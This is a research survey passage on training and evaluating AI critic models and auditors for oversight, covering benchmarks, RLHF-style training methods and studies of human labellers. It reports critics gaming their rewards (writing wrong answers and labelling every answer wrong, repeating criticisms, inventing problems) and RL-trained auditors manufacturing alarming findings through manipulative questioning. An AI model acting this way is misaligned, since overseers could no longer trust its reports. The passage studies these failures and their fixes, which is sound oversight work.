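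Later evidence supports ranking by severity. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes a test on proofs from machine learning papers, in which GPT-5.6 Sol is told that every published proof has some defect and asked how much work this one would take to repair. The test covered 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. A random proof from the first group scored higher than a random proof from the second with a probability of 0.81. A cut-off at the middle of the scale would catch 12 of the 17 and wrongly flag 2 of the 13. If every proof does have some defect, asking only whether a proof has a problem would flag all 30.

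### How benchmarks score a critique

Benchmarks for critics differ mainly in how they measure whether a critique is good. The easiest way is to check its verdict, as CriticBench does when it counts a critique as good if it correctly calls the answer right or wrong. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read the critiques and judge their quality. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but in almost a third of those the critique was poor. Another 14.6% of all the critiques were good but had the wrong verdict.

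Locating the error is a stricter test of a critic. In ProcessBench, the critic reads a worked mathematics solution and must identify the first faulty step, if there is one. Pandit and colleagues use the same task on harder material, 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A critic that scored 78 on ProcessBench scored 37 on these solutions. GPT-5 did best of the 29 systems tested, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% at judging individual steps and 70.6% at finding the first error. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better.

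A critic can flag the right step for the wrong reason, and a score based only on the error's location will still count the critique as correct. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its trained critic with a problem about four consecutive even integers, starting at x, whose sum is a perfect square y². The solution's second step asserts that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper treats this step as the error, and the critic flags it, saying that the condition is "too strong" and y need only be even. But the condition is true. Since x is even and x + 3 = (y/2)², the number y/2 must be odd, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. The step arguably lacks a justification, but the critique rejects a correct claim, and a policy that revised its answer accordingly would learn something false.

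A critic can also find the first error in a proof but miss others. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore adds a measure called coverage, the share of proofs in which the critic catches every known error.

When critiques are free text, a judge, usually another model, has to decide whether the critic's comment describes the same flaw as the reference. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserts errors into research papers and has a model judge whether any of the reviewer's comments identifies them. *MMPCBench* (2026) uses a panel of three models, which agreed with human annotators 78% of the time. Judges can disagree a good deal about how many flaws there are. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of the steps in a set of mathematics solutions as wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 labeled only 10.1% of them as wrong. A critic's measured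 precision could change considerably depending on which model supplied the labels.

Inserted errors also introduce bias, because they can be easier to catch than real ones. On the 42 designs for which Mahmud had both real and inserted bugs, the 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases, but missed a bug made by automatically changing a single operator in only 9 of 504. Bugs that a person inserts by hand, like those in the CriticGPT tests, may be subtler than these automatic changes, but recall on inserted errors is still best read as an upper estimate.

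RealCritic avoids references by having the critic also write a corrected solution, and scoring the critique by whether the final answer is right. This is closer to how critiques are used in training, and the results can differ greatly from quality ratings. In *CriticEval* (2024), an early benchmark, critiques by a 20-billion-parameter model were rated 7.5 on tasks with definite answers, and human critiques were rated 8.0. When that model revised answers using its own critiques, the corrections scored 10.3, compared with 50.5 when it used the human critiques.

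A successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was any good, because the model may have just solved the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this. An average over all revisions also hides the damage done to answers that were already right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separately reports how often revisions correct wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. It found critics that looked similar overall, even though some rarely prompted any change and others prompted too many. Farrag's results show why both numbers matter. When critics correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed its tests, and 85.1% passed the strictest ones. When they rejected a program that was still considered correct after the second check, 28.9% of their fixes broke it or wouldn't run.

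All these methods need an answer key. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get one for problems too hard for people to solve or grade. Models write questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. Other models judge each critique, and people decide when the judges disagree. An answer counts as correct if no critique of it succeeds, even though the critics may have missed an error. A critic's score also combines its ability to spot errors with its ability to write hard questions, so a high score could mostly reflect the questions it wrote.

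A critic's score can go out of date quickly when the underlying model is upgraded, even if the benchmark is still current. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares successive models' reviews of research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 raised a lack of novelty in 18% of its reviews, and later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%. A developer who measured the older critic and then upgraded would have a critic that makes quite different complaints.

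Benchmark prompts also usually include an instruction to look for errors. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found that models noticed flawed premises in questions far less often without that instruction. In *RPCBench* (2026), which hides false premises in requests for recommendations, 11 models caught 52% of them on average. During training, a critic is always told to look for errors, but usually in the answer, so it may miss a flaw in the question.

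For training, the most important omission from these benchmarks is a comparison of the flaws a labeller or judge notices with and without the critiques. A critic can score well on every one of these benchmarks and still add nothing if the labeller or judge would have noticed the same flaws alone.

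## How critics are trained

To train a critic, developers have to score many thousands of critiques, and they can rarely pay an expert to check each one. Instead, they have compared critiques with human-written ones, had people rank them, tested whether using the critique to revise an answer improves it, or compared the critic's verdict with a known answer. Each method misses part of what makes a critique good, and training can leave the critic weak in that part.

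### Copying what labellers wrote

The simplest method is imitation, which Saunders and colleagues used to train a model to criticise summaries. They collected the data in rounds, starting with labellers writing more than 6,000 questions on about 2,000 passages, and summaries that answered them. A model trained on this data wrote new summaries, labellers criticised them, and the next model learned both to summarise and to criticise. Labellers then judged that model's critiques, and the researchers added these judgements to the training data.

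A critic trained by imitation learns to point out what the labeller noticed. If a labeller overlooked a serious flaw and complained about a spelling mistake, the critic is trained to complain about the spelling mistake too. The example critiques were also all of answers that a labeller had faulted, so the critic will criticise any answer, even a perfect one. To work around this, Saunders and colleagues had the same model estimate the probability that an answer has a flaw before they asked for a critique. Once they had the critique, the model estimated the probability that it was helpful.

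### Planted bugs and ranked critiques

People can often recognise a better critique than they could write themselves, so McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on rankings. A contractor planted a bug in code written by ChatGPT, as in the list function example, and described it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor then ran an existing critic three times on the edited code. If all three critiques caught the bug, the contractor was supposed to try a subtler one. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one twice, so that the bugs would get harder to catch as the critics improved.

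Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique's overall quality and marked whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. The researchers then used the overall rankings for ordinary RLHF, with a reward model and PPO. Going by the reported token counts, the data covered roughly 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unedited ones.

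The planted bug affects the reward only indirectly, by giving contractors something definite to look for when they rank critiques. Without it, a contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique left out, and may prefer the critique with the nicer style. Many unedited answers also contain no serious flaw to find. Contractors disagreed more often when ranking critiques of unedited code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse on both planted and natural bugs in tests that GPT-4 scored. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent rankings produced a poor reward model.

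To estimate how much critic training helped, OpenAI researchers trained critics of many sizes, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and so did models trained as critics. Extrapolating the trend for ordinary ChatGPT models suggests that such a model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

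That figure overstates the method's performance, because it comes from planted bugs like the ones in the training data. On bugs that contractors had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But the production version of ChatGPT had also received far more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on these natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a training budget closer to its own.

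### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT raise few false alarms but miss more problems. McAleese and colleagues compensated with a search procedure that runs after training, called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted piece of the answer, called a highlight.

1. Append the characters that open a highlight, so that the critic has to quote something, and sample four continuations.
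2. Keep the two critiques that the reward model scores highest.
3. Remove the end marker from each, open another highlight, and sample four more continuations of each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds, which produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest value of

score = reward model's score + w × number of highlights.

The weight w sets how much each highlight adds to a critique's total score. Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward-model score of 1.0, and a longer one with four highlights has a score of 0.7. With w = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique scores higher. With w = 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one does. The reward model's score stops the critic from padding. The quoting requirement can't do this alone, because the critic can quote text that has nothing wrong with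 it.

McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. Longer critiques of natural bugs were more comprehensive but more often contained nitpicks or invented problems. The researchers mostly used the setting that averaged four highlights. Running the same search on ordinary ChatGPT also made its critiques more comprehensive, but they were never as precise as CriticGPT's, so the search doesn't replace the training.

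Nobody knows which point on the curve is best for training a policy. To find out, developers would have to collect labels and train a policy separately for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

### Having models plant the bugs

Contractors are slow and expensive, and the bugs they plant differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant bugs instead. Two later projects tried something similar to train models that repair code, and both had trouble keeping the bugs realistic. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model simply told to insert bugs made superficial one-line changes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one model both to break working programs and to fix them, and counts a bug as valid if the program runs and fails at least one test. When that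 was the only requirement, the bugs became less like those found in real code, so the project added reference bugs to make them more realistic. Neither project trained critics, but a critic trained on such bugs would presumably get good at finding unrealistic ones.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct revision

Ranking critiques still takes people. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, removed them by testing what a critique achieves. Their method, CTRL, gives the critic a programming problem x and a first solution y′. The critic writes a critique c, ending in a verdict of correct or incorrect, and a second model reads all three and writes a revised solution y. The aim is to maximise

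J = E[R(y)],

where R(y) is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over problems, first solutions, critiques and revisions. Only the critic changes during training. The answering model stays fixed, and the critic never sees the test results.

Good critiques are too rare at the start for this reward alone to work well, so Xie and colleagues first trained the critic by imitation. They tested each initial solution and gave the critic a hint based on the result. If the solution passed some tests and failed others, for example, the hint included the exact error message. The critic wrote a critique using the hint, and they then trained it to produce the same critique without the hint. This taught it to judge solutions better but hardly improved the revisions. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, revisions based on its critiques turned 3.5% of all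 solutions from wrong to right and 3.0% from right to wrong. Only 7.9% had been right to begin with, so the revisions broke more than a third of the working programs.

Reinforcement learning fixed most of this. The reward is noisy because a good critique can precede a bad revision, and Xie and colleagues found that PPO's value network couldn't estimate critique quality reliably. They switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value network. It samples several critiques of the same solution, gets one revision for each, and scores each critique by

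A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight revisions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successful critiques get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critiques get no score, and the critic learns nothing from that problem.

After this stage, one round of critique and revision raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 7.9% to 11.8%. The untrained model had reached 11.8% only when it could see the test results while writing its critiques. Five rounds raised the pass rate to 16.2%, a relative gain of 106.1%, which is the paper's headline figure. The other gains are more modest. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The untrained critic is Qwen2.5-Coder, the model from which Xie and colleagues trained their critic.

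| Answering model | Test | No critique | Untrained critic, five rounds | CTRL critic, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeContests | 7.9 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 77.8 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.6 | 19.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.3 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.7 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

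On the hardest test, the trained critic helped GPT-4o, a stronger model it had never worked with in training. But on LiveCodeBench, it helped GPT-4o less than the untrained critic did.

A reward for successful revisions also doesn't require the critique to be true, or even to be a critique. A critic would score very well by solving the problem and writing out the solution. In their work on DeepCritic, Yang and colleagues saw a rival model do this without any such reward. They told it to stop at the first faulty step of a mathematics solution, but it often continued to the end and gave the correct answer, so they reported its revision results separately. A critic that supplies answers can't help oversee a policy that can solve problems the critic can't.

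### Adding a reward for the verdict

Xi and colleagues found another weakness in the revision reward. They trained critics on school mathematics problems with three versions of it:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise
- the revised answer's score minus the original's, so that fixing an answer earns 1 and spoiling one costs 1
- 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revision is wrong

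Critics trained on the first two rewards became conservative. They rarely spoiled right answers, but they didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. Those two rewards should behave alike, because subtracting the original answer's score, which doesn't depend on the critique, doesn't change which critique of a given answer is best. The third reward made critics aggressive, so they fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones.

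To see why, suppose a critic is 70% confident that an answer is right, and that the answering model, when criticised, spoils 40% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones. Criticism then has a 28% chance of spoiling the answer and a 9% chance of fixing it. Under the first reward, the critic does better by approving. Under the third, the penalty for spoiling an answer is only 0.2, so objecting has an expected loss of 0.056 and an expected gain of 0.09, and the critic does better by objecting. The choice of reward changes whether an unsure critic approves or objects, but a good critic would be unsure less often. Xi and colleagues found that each of the three rewards made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

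Critique-RL therefore rewards the verdict separately. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second stage adds a reward for a correct revision, keeps a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalises the critic for diverging too far from the first-stage critic. The next table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The answering model alone got 36.9% right.

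| Critic's training | Right after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL's method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The second stage does fairly well alone because it already includes a reward for the verdict. Running the first stage beforehand added about one point.

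The paper's abstract reports gains of 9.02% and 5.70% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The first is the average percentage-point gain on three test sets of the kind used in training, and the second is the average on two others. Both compare Critique-RL with an answering model that has no critic and gets no second attempt. Compared with CTRL's method, Critique-RL's average gains are about 3.9 and 2.5 points. The gains were also smaller when the answering model was much stronger than the critic. With a 72-billion-parameter model answering, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%.

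*ProCrit* (2026) uses a similar pair of rewards to train a critic for detecting sarcasm in images with captions. It gives no reward for feedback that doesn't lead to a visible improvement, which removes the incentive to pad critiques with generic advice.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic rewarded for judging whether a solution is correct can earn the reward about half the time by guessing. DeepCritic makes guesses less likely to succeed by using the same task as ProcessBench, so the critic earns its reward only if it names the first wrong step or correctly reports that there is none.

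Before this stage, Yang and colleagues trained the critic to imitate about 4,500 long critiques written by a larger model. The larger model criticised each step, then either checked the step in a different way or looked for mistakes in its first critique, and merged the two critiques. They kept only solutions where the second round of verdicts matched human labels on every step. The first critiques had missed 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps in the final set, so the critic saw many examples of a second critique correcting the first.

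Labels for individual steps are expensive, so Yang and colleagues also tried making them automatically. They cut a solution off after each step and had a model finish it several times. They marked a step as the first error if no attempt from that step or any later one reached the known answer, but most attempts from every earlier step did. This method can mislabel a sound step that leaves the model with a hard problem, but it still worked fairly well. On a score that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, imitation raised the critic from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.5 with 14,200 automatic labels, or to 67.1 with 40,700 human ones. Because the two sets differ in size, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from label quality.

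Even a critic that names the right step can give a false reason, as DeepCritic did in the example about consecutive even integers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic on its reasons as well as its scores. The critic reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had given the same proof a score s, and the critic's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. With this reward alone, the critic could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the problems. So experts also rated a sample of the critic's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's rating, so a right score backed by invented problems earns little or nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But these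 ratings came from the second model, and the critic was trained to raise them, so the true improvement may be smaller.

### Training one model to answer and to criticise

The critics above are trained separately from the models they criticise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained a single model to answer questions and criticise answers at the same time. The model writes several answers to a mathematics question, and the researchers keep one right and one wrong answer for it to criticise later. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.7 for a critique with the right verdict. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 59.3% of problems on average, against 56.7% for one trained only to answer. Its verdicts were right 78.6% of the time, against 73.8% for one trained only to criticise.

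Training the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong answers made its verdicts more accurate. With a random selection, their accuracy fell to 74.9%, because most answers in training were wrong and the critic could do well by leaning towards "wrong".

When a model was trained only to critique its own fresh answers, it learned to write wrong answers, which is easy, and then label every answer wrong, which earned the full reward for each verdict. This problem is serious for any scheme in which a critic's score depends on answers it can influence. Using a fixed set of answers solved it, as did also rewarding the model for answering correctly. *Critique-Coder* (2025) found a similar benefit from combining critique training with ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems. The combination beat ordinary reinforcement learning alone by 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench, while critique training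 alone did worse than either.

Developers can also adjust how readily such a critic rejects answers by changing its rewards. When Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.8 for correctly rejecting an answer and 0.6 for correctly approving one, the critic rejected more answers. With those rewards, rejecting has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. Swapping the two rewards raises the threshold to about 57%. A developer could use this to match the critic to the share of flawed answers it will see.

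### Critics that game their own reward

When a critic's reward depends on a model's assessment of its critiques, the critic can learn to raise the reward without writing better critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a judge that writes critiques before its verdict, and rewarding it for making the same points as human critics. At first the reward measured only recall, and the judge learned to make too many criticisms. The next version of the reward combined recall with precision. Late in training, the judge began repeating the same criticism, and its reward for matching the human critiques rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

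Anthropic encountered a more worrying form of the problem when it trained auditors. An auditor is a model that questions another model, called the target, over many turns and reports any troubling behaviour. Unlike a critic, it has to draw out the flaw before reporting it, but it can raise false alarms in the same way. Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They first scored each investigation by itself, in two ways. One reward rose with how concerning the target's behaviour appeared. The other was all or nothing, and used targets with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions.

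Both rewards taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Under the first reward, the auditor began pressing targets for confessions, and under the second it became aggressive and manipulative. Such questioning can cause the behaviour that the auditor then reports.

Two changes fixed most of this. First, a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, instead of scoring each separately. This reward was harder to game, perhaps because an unsupported conclusion stands out next to a well-supported one. Second, half the training used targets with no planted behaviour, so any hidden behaviour the auditor reported was a false alarm. Rosu and Wang found that the comparisons did not keep false alarms low without these harmless targets.

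The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and noting how the target's responses changed, rather than pushing for confessions. It also did well on targets whose hidden behaviour came from training rather than instructions. Harmless targets serve the same purpose in training an auditor as sound answers do in training a critic. CriticGPT had few sound answers to train on, because contractors had inserted bugs into most of its training answers.

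### Tasks with no answer key

Nearly all of these critics needed an answer key, or a substitute for one, during training, but none of them needs one in use.

| Method | What the training needed |
|---|---|
| Imitation, by Saunders and colleagues | Critiques that people wrote |
| CriticGPT | Planted bugs, and people's rankings of critiques |
| CTRL | Tests for each programming problem |
| Critique-RL and joint training | Known final answers |
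| DeepCritic | Labels for each step, from people or worked out from known answers |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for proofs and for critiques |
| Auditor training | Targets with planted behaviours, and targets without any |

For tasks without known answers, developers could train a critic where answers are known and hope that the skill carries over. The evidence for this is thin. The "out-of-domain" tests for Critique-RL mostly covered more mathematics. Xie and colleagues had their programming critic choose the better of two GPT-4o answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

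A model's scores can also replace the answer key. Xi and colleagues did this for news summaries, using an existing reward model to rate each summary before and after revision. Training reduced the critic's average error in predicting these ratings from 2.77 points to 0.98, and its critiques led to slightly higher-rated summaries than an untrained critic's. But the same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the result, so a flaw it misses would go unnoticed in both training and testing. The experiment also can't show whether people would find the summaries any better.

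Shao and colleagues began with expert labels and then phased them out. For each new proof, their critic wrote many analyses, and the model checked whether the problems they listed were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no problem held up, the proof counted as correct. These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and they agreed well with experts in spot checks. But any kind of error that the critic always misses would be labeled correct in the next round's training data.

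Planting flaws seems more promising for tasks that people can't judge, since damaging an answer is easier than finding what is wrong with it. A contractor who couldn't assess a long economic forecast could still reverse one of its assumptions and know what a critic should find. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, so they couldn't have planted the unknown security hole that Saunders and colleagues imagined. CriticGPT also became worse at reporting kinds of flaw that were rare in its training data.

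## Critiques given to human labellers

Planted flaws are useful for testing labellers as well as for training critics. A labeller who lowers an answer's rating after reading a critique may have seen a real flaw or believed in an imaginary one. Researchers cannot tell which from the rating alone, and planting a flaw helps them do so.

### Six reviewers for every question

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether their critic helped labellers review summaries. They chose long passages, where they expected help to matter more, and collected three summaries for each question about a passage. Their model wrote one, a labeller wrote another honestly, and the same labeller wrote a third with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six people who hadn't seen the passage then reviewed the summaries, so each summary had one reviewer with the critic's help and one without.

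The reviewers listed every flaw they could think of and rated the summary from 1 to 7. Those with help also saw up to eight distinct critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

Reviewers who were given critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who weren't. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted reviewers, and gave them an average rating of 4.9, compared with 5.6. These results don't prove that the labels improved, because people who believed every critique would also list more flaws and give lower ratings. If all ratings fell by the same amount, the policy wouldn't change, since a reward model trained on comparisons learns only which answer is better.

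The writer of each misleading summary knew the flaw planted in it and checked whether reviewers had found it. Reviewers with help found the flaw 45% of the time and those without help 27% of the time, each with a standard error of 5 points. The writer also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. The valid share was similar in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without, so the extra criticisms made with help weren't mostly bad ones that reviewers had accepted too easily.

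The absolute number of invalid criticisms rose, however. Valid criticisms went from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones went from about 0.23 to 0.39. Reviewers who were given eight critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Most of the additional criticisms were about minor flaws, typically omissions from the summary, though reviewers also found more of the serious ones. The critic was trained on data from the same pool of labellers, and Saunders and colleagues describe it as a way to make those labellers more careful. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a critic can reveal flaws its own labellers could never have found. The reviewers were also listing flaws, whereas labellers in RLHF choose between answers. The researchers had first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with.

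### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT used a harder task and more experienced people. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code. For the assisted reviews, McAleese and colleagues filled in the review form with CriticGPT's critique before the contractor started. Contractors often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own.

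Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing their source. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors in 62.8% of comparisons. They preferred critiques written by contractors working with CriticGPT to those of unaided contractors in 60.4%. The difference between the two figures is within the margin of error, so these comparisons show no benefit from adding a person to CriticGPT.

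Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. No setting of CriticGPT's search procedure matched this combination of completeness and precision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) takes a less favourable view, stating that CriticGPT could not help the team exceed the AI's own performance. This is true of completeness, because a contractor who mostly deletes comments can remove false alarms but won't find the flaws that the critic missed.

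The naturally occurring bugs were also easier to find than they sound, because each came from an answer that a contractor had already marked down with a clear explanation of the problem. The comparison therefore can't show whether critics help with natural bugs that people overlook.

People may also prefer a critique that doesn't lead them to the right label. In an experiment in their appendix, McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques improve labels. They gave contractors two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. Seeing a critique of each solution made no significant difference, and the paper calls these results "broadly negative".

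McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but used only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search procedure. Critics are much better now, so the experiment may be weak evidence of what current ones would achieve. Still, it found no benefit, and of all the tests in the paper it is the closest to what labellers do in RLHF.

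### A second look at "flawless" answers

Critics might also find errors in labels that a company already has. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without its search procedure, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the answers weren't code, so they were unlike the critic's training data. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

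The critic found hundreds of errors, but these two percentages don't show that it made reviewers four times as effective. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic alleged a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had alleged a problem in a quarter of the answers, for instance, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the whole set, the same share that a second contractor found without critiques. The critic may also have flagged worse-than-average answers, in which a second contractor would have noticed more problems even without its help. A fairer test would have had contractors review the same answers with and without the critiques.

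A critic model could save a company a lot of work by identifying which answers to review again. When researchers prioritised answers whose critiques scored highly on their reward model, contractors were more likely to find a problem, and the critiques contained fewer invented problems.

The audit also had no answer key, so the 24% is the share of critiques that convinced a contractor. The share that were right could be higher or lower.

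### When people trust the assistant too much

Whether contractors are convinced by the right critiques depends on how people treat advice from an AI that usually knows more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* by telling people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They compared different kinds of help against a baseline called open consultancy, in which a model chooses an answer and argues for it without a critic replying. This baseline is hard to beat because the model was right on 75% of the questions, and a person could match that score by always agreeing with it.

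In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the model's 75%. People who had read both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, which was not a significant improvement. But on questions where the model was wrong, reading both arguments made people more accurate.

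In the second experiment, people had more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final answer. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those who received the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for the other half. Ten people who worked without any AI help also averaged 73%.

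After doing their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever people confirmed one of the model's claims, they became surer of its conclusion. The research questions instead made people slower to accept right answers, but no more sceptical of wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple forms of help and two-choice questions, and that some participants may not have been well motivated. In the first experiment, people typically spent seven minutes on a question and couldn't consult outside sources. In the second, experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to be useful. Neither experiment tested critiques. The closest thing to one was the argument for the option the model had rejected, which was part of the only help that worked when the model was wrong.

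Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an AI's output mislead people. Their participants checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, while seeing various parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The analysis focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided people when the fact-checker was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence also helped people when the fact-checker was right, and they did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

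Two larger projects covered a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. They tried showing people three candidate answers in random order, and also dividing each question into subtasks, most of which the model had already filled in. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

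| Help | Study | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and evidence | Jain and colleagues | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Two candidate answers | Xu and colleagues | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Three candidate answers | Shi and colleagues | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks, mostly filled in | Shi and colleagues | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and questions differ, and Shi and colleagues caution that their own comparisons are observational. But in every row, the assistance helped people more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Average accuracy can hide this difference. With the subtasks, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, even though they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On one set of unsafe plans for AI agents, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

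In these studies the AI suggested answers, whereas a critic argues against one. A labeller who trusted a critic too much would therefore make different mistakes, marking down sound answers after false alarms and perhaps passing flawed answers in which the critic had found nothing. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a critique is safer if it gives the labeller something to check, such as the two-line test for the faulty list function, than if it gives only a verdict. Something similar may hold for judge models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that critics helped only when they could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge also checked their claims instead of just summarising them.

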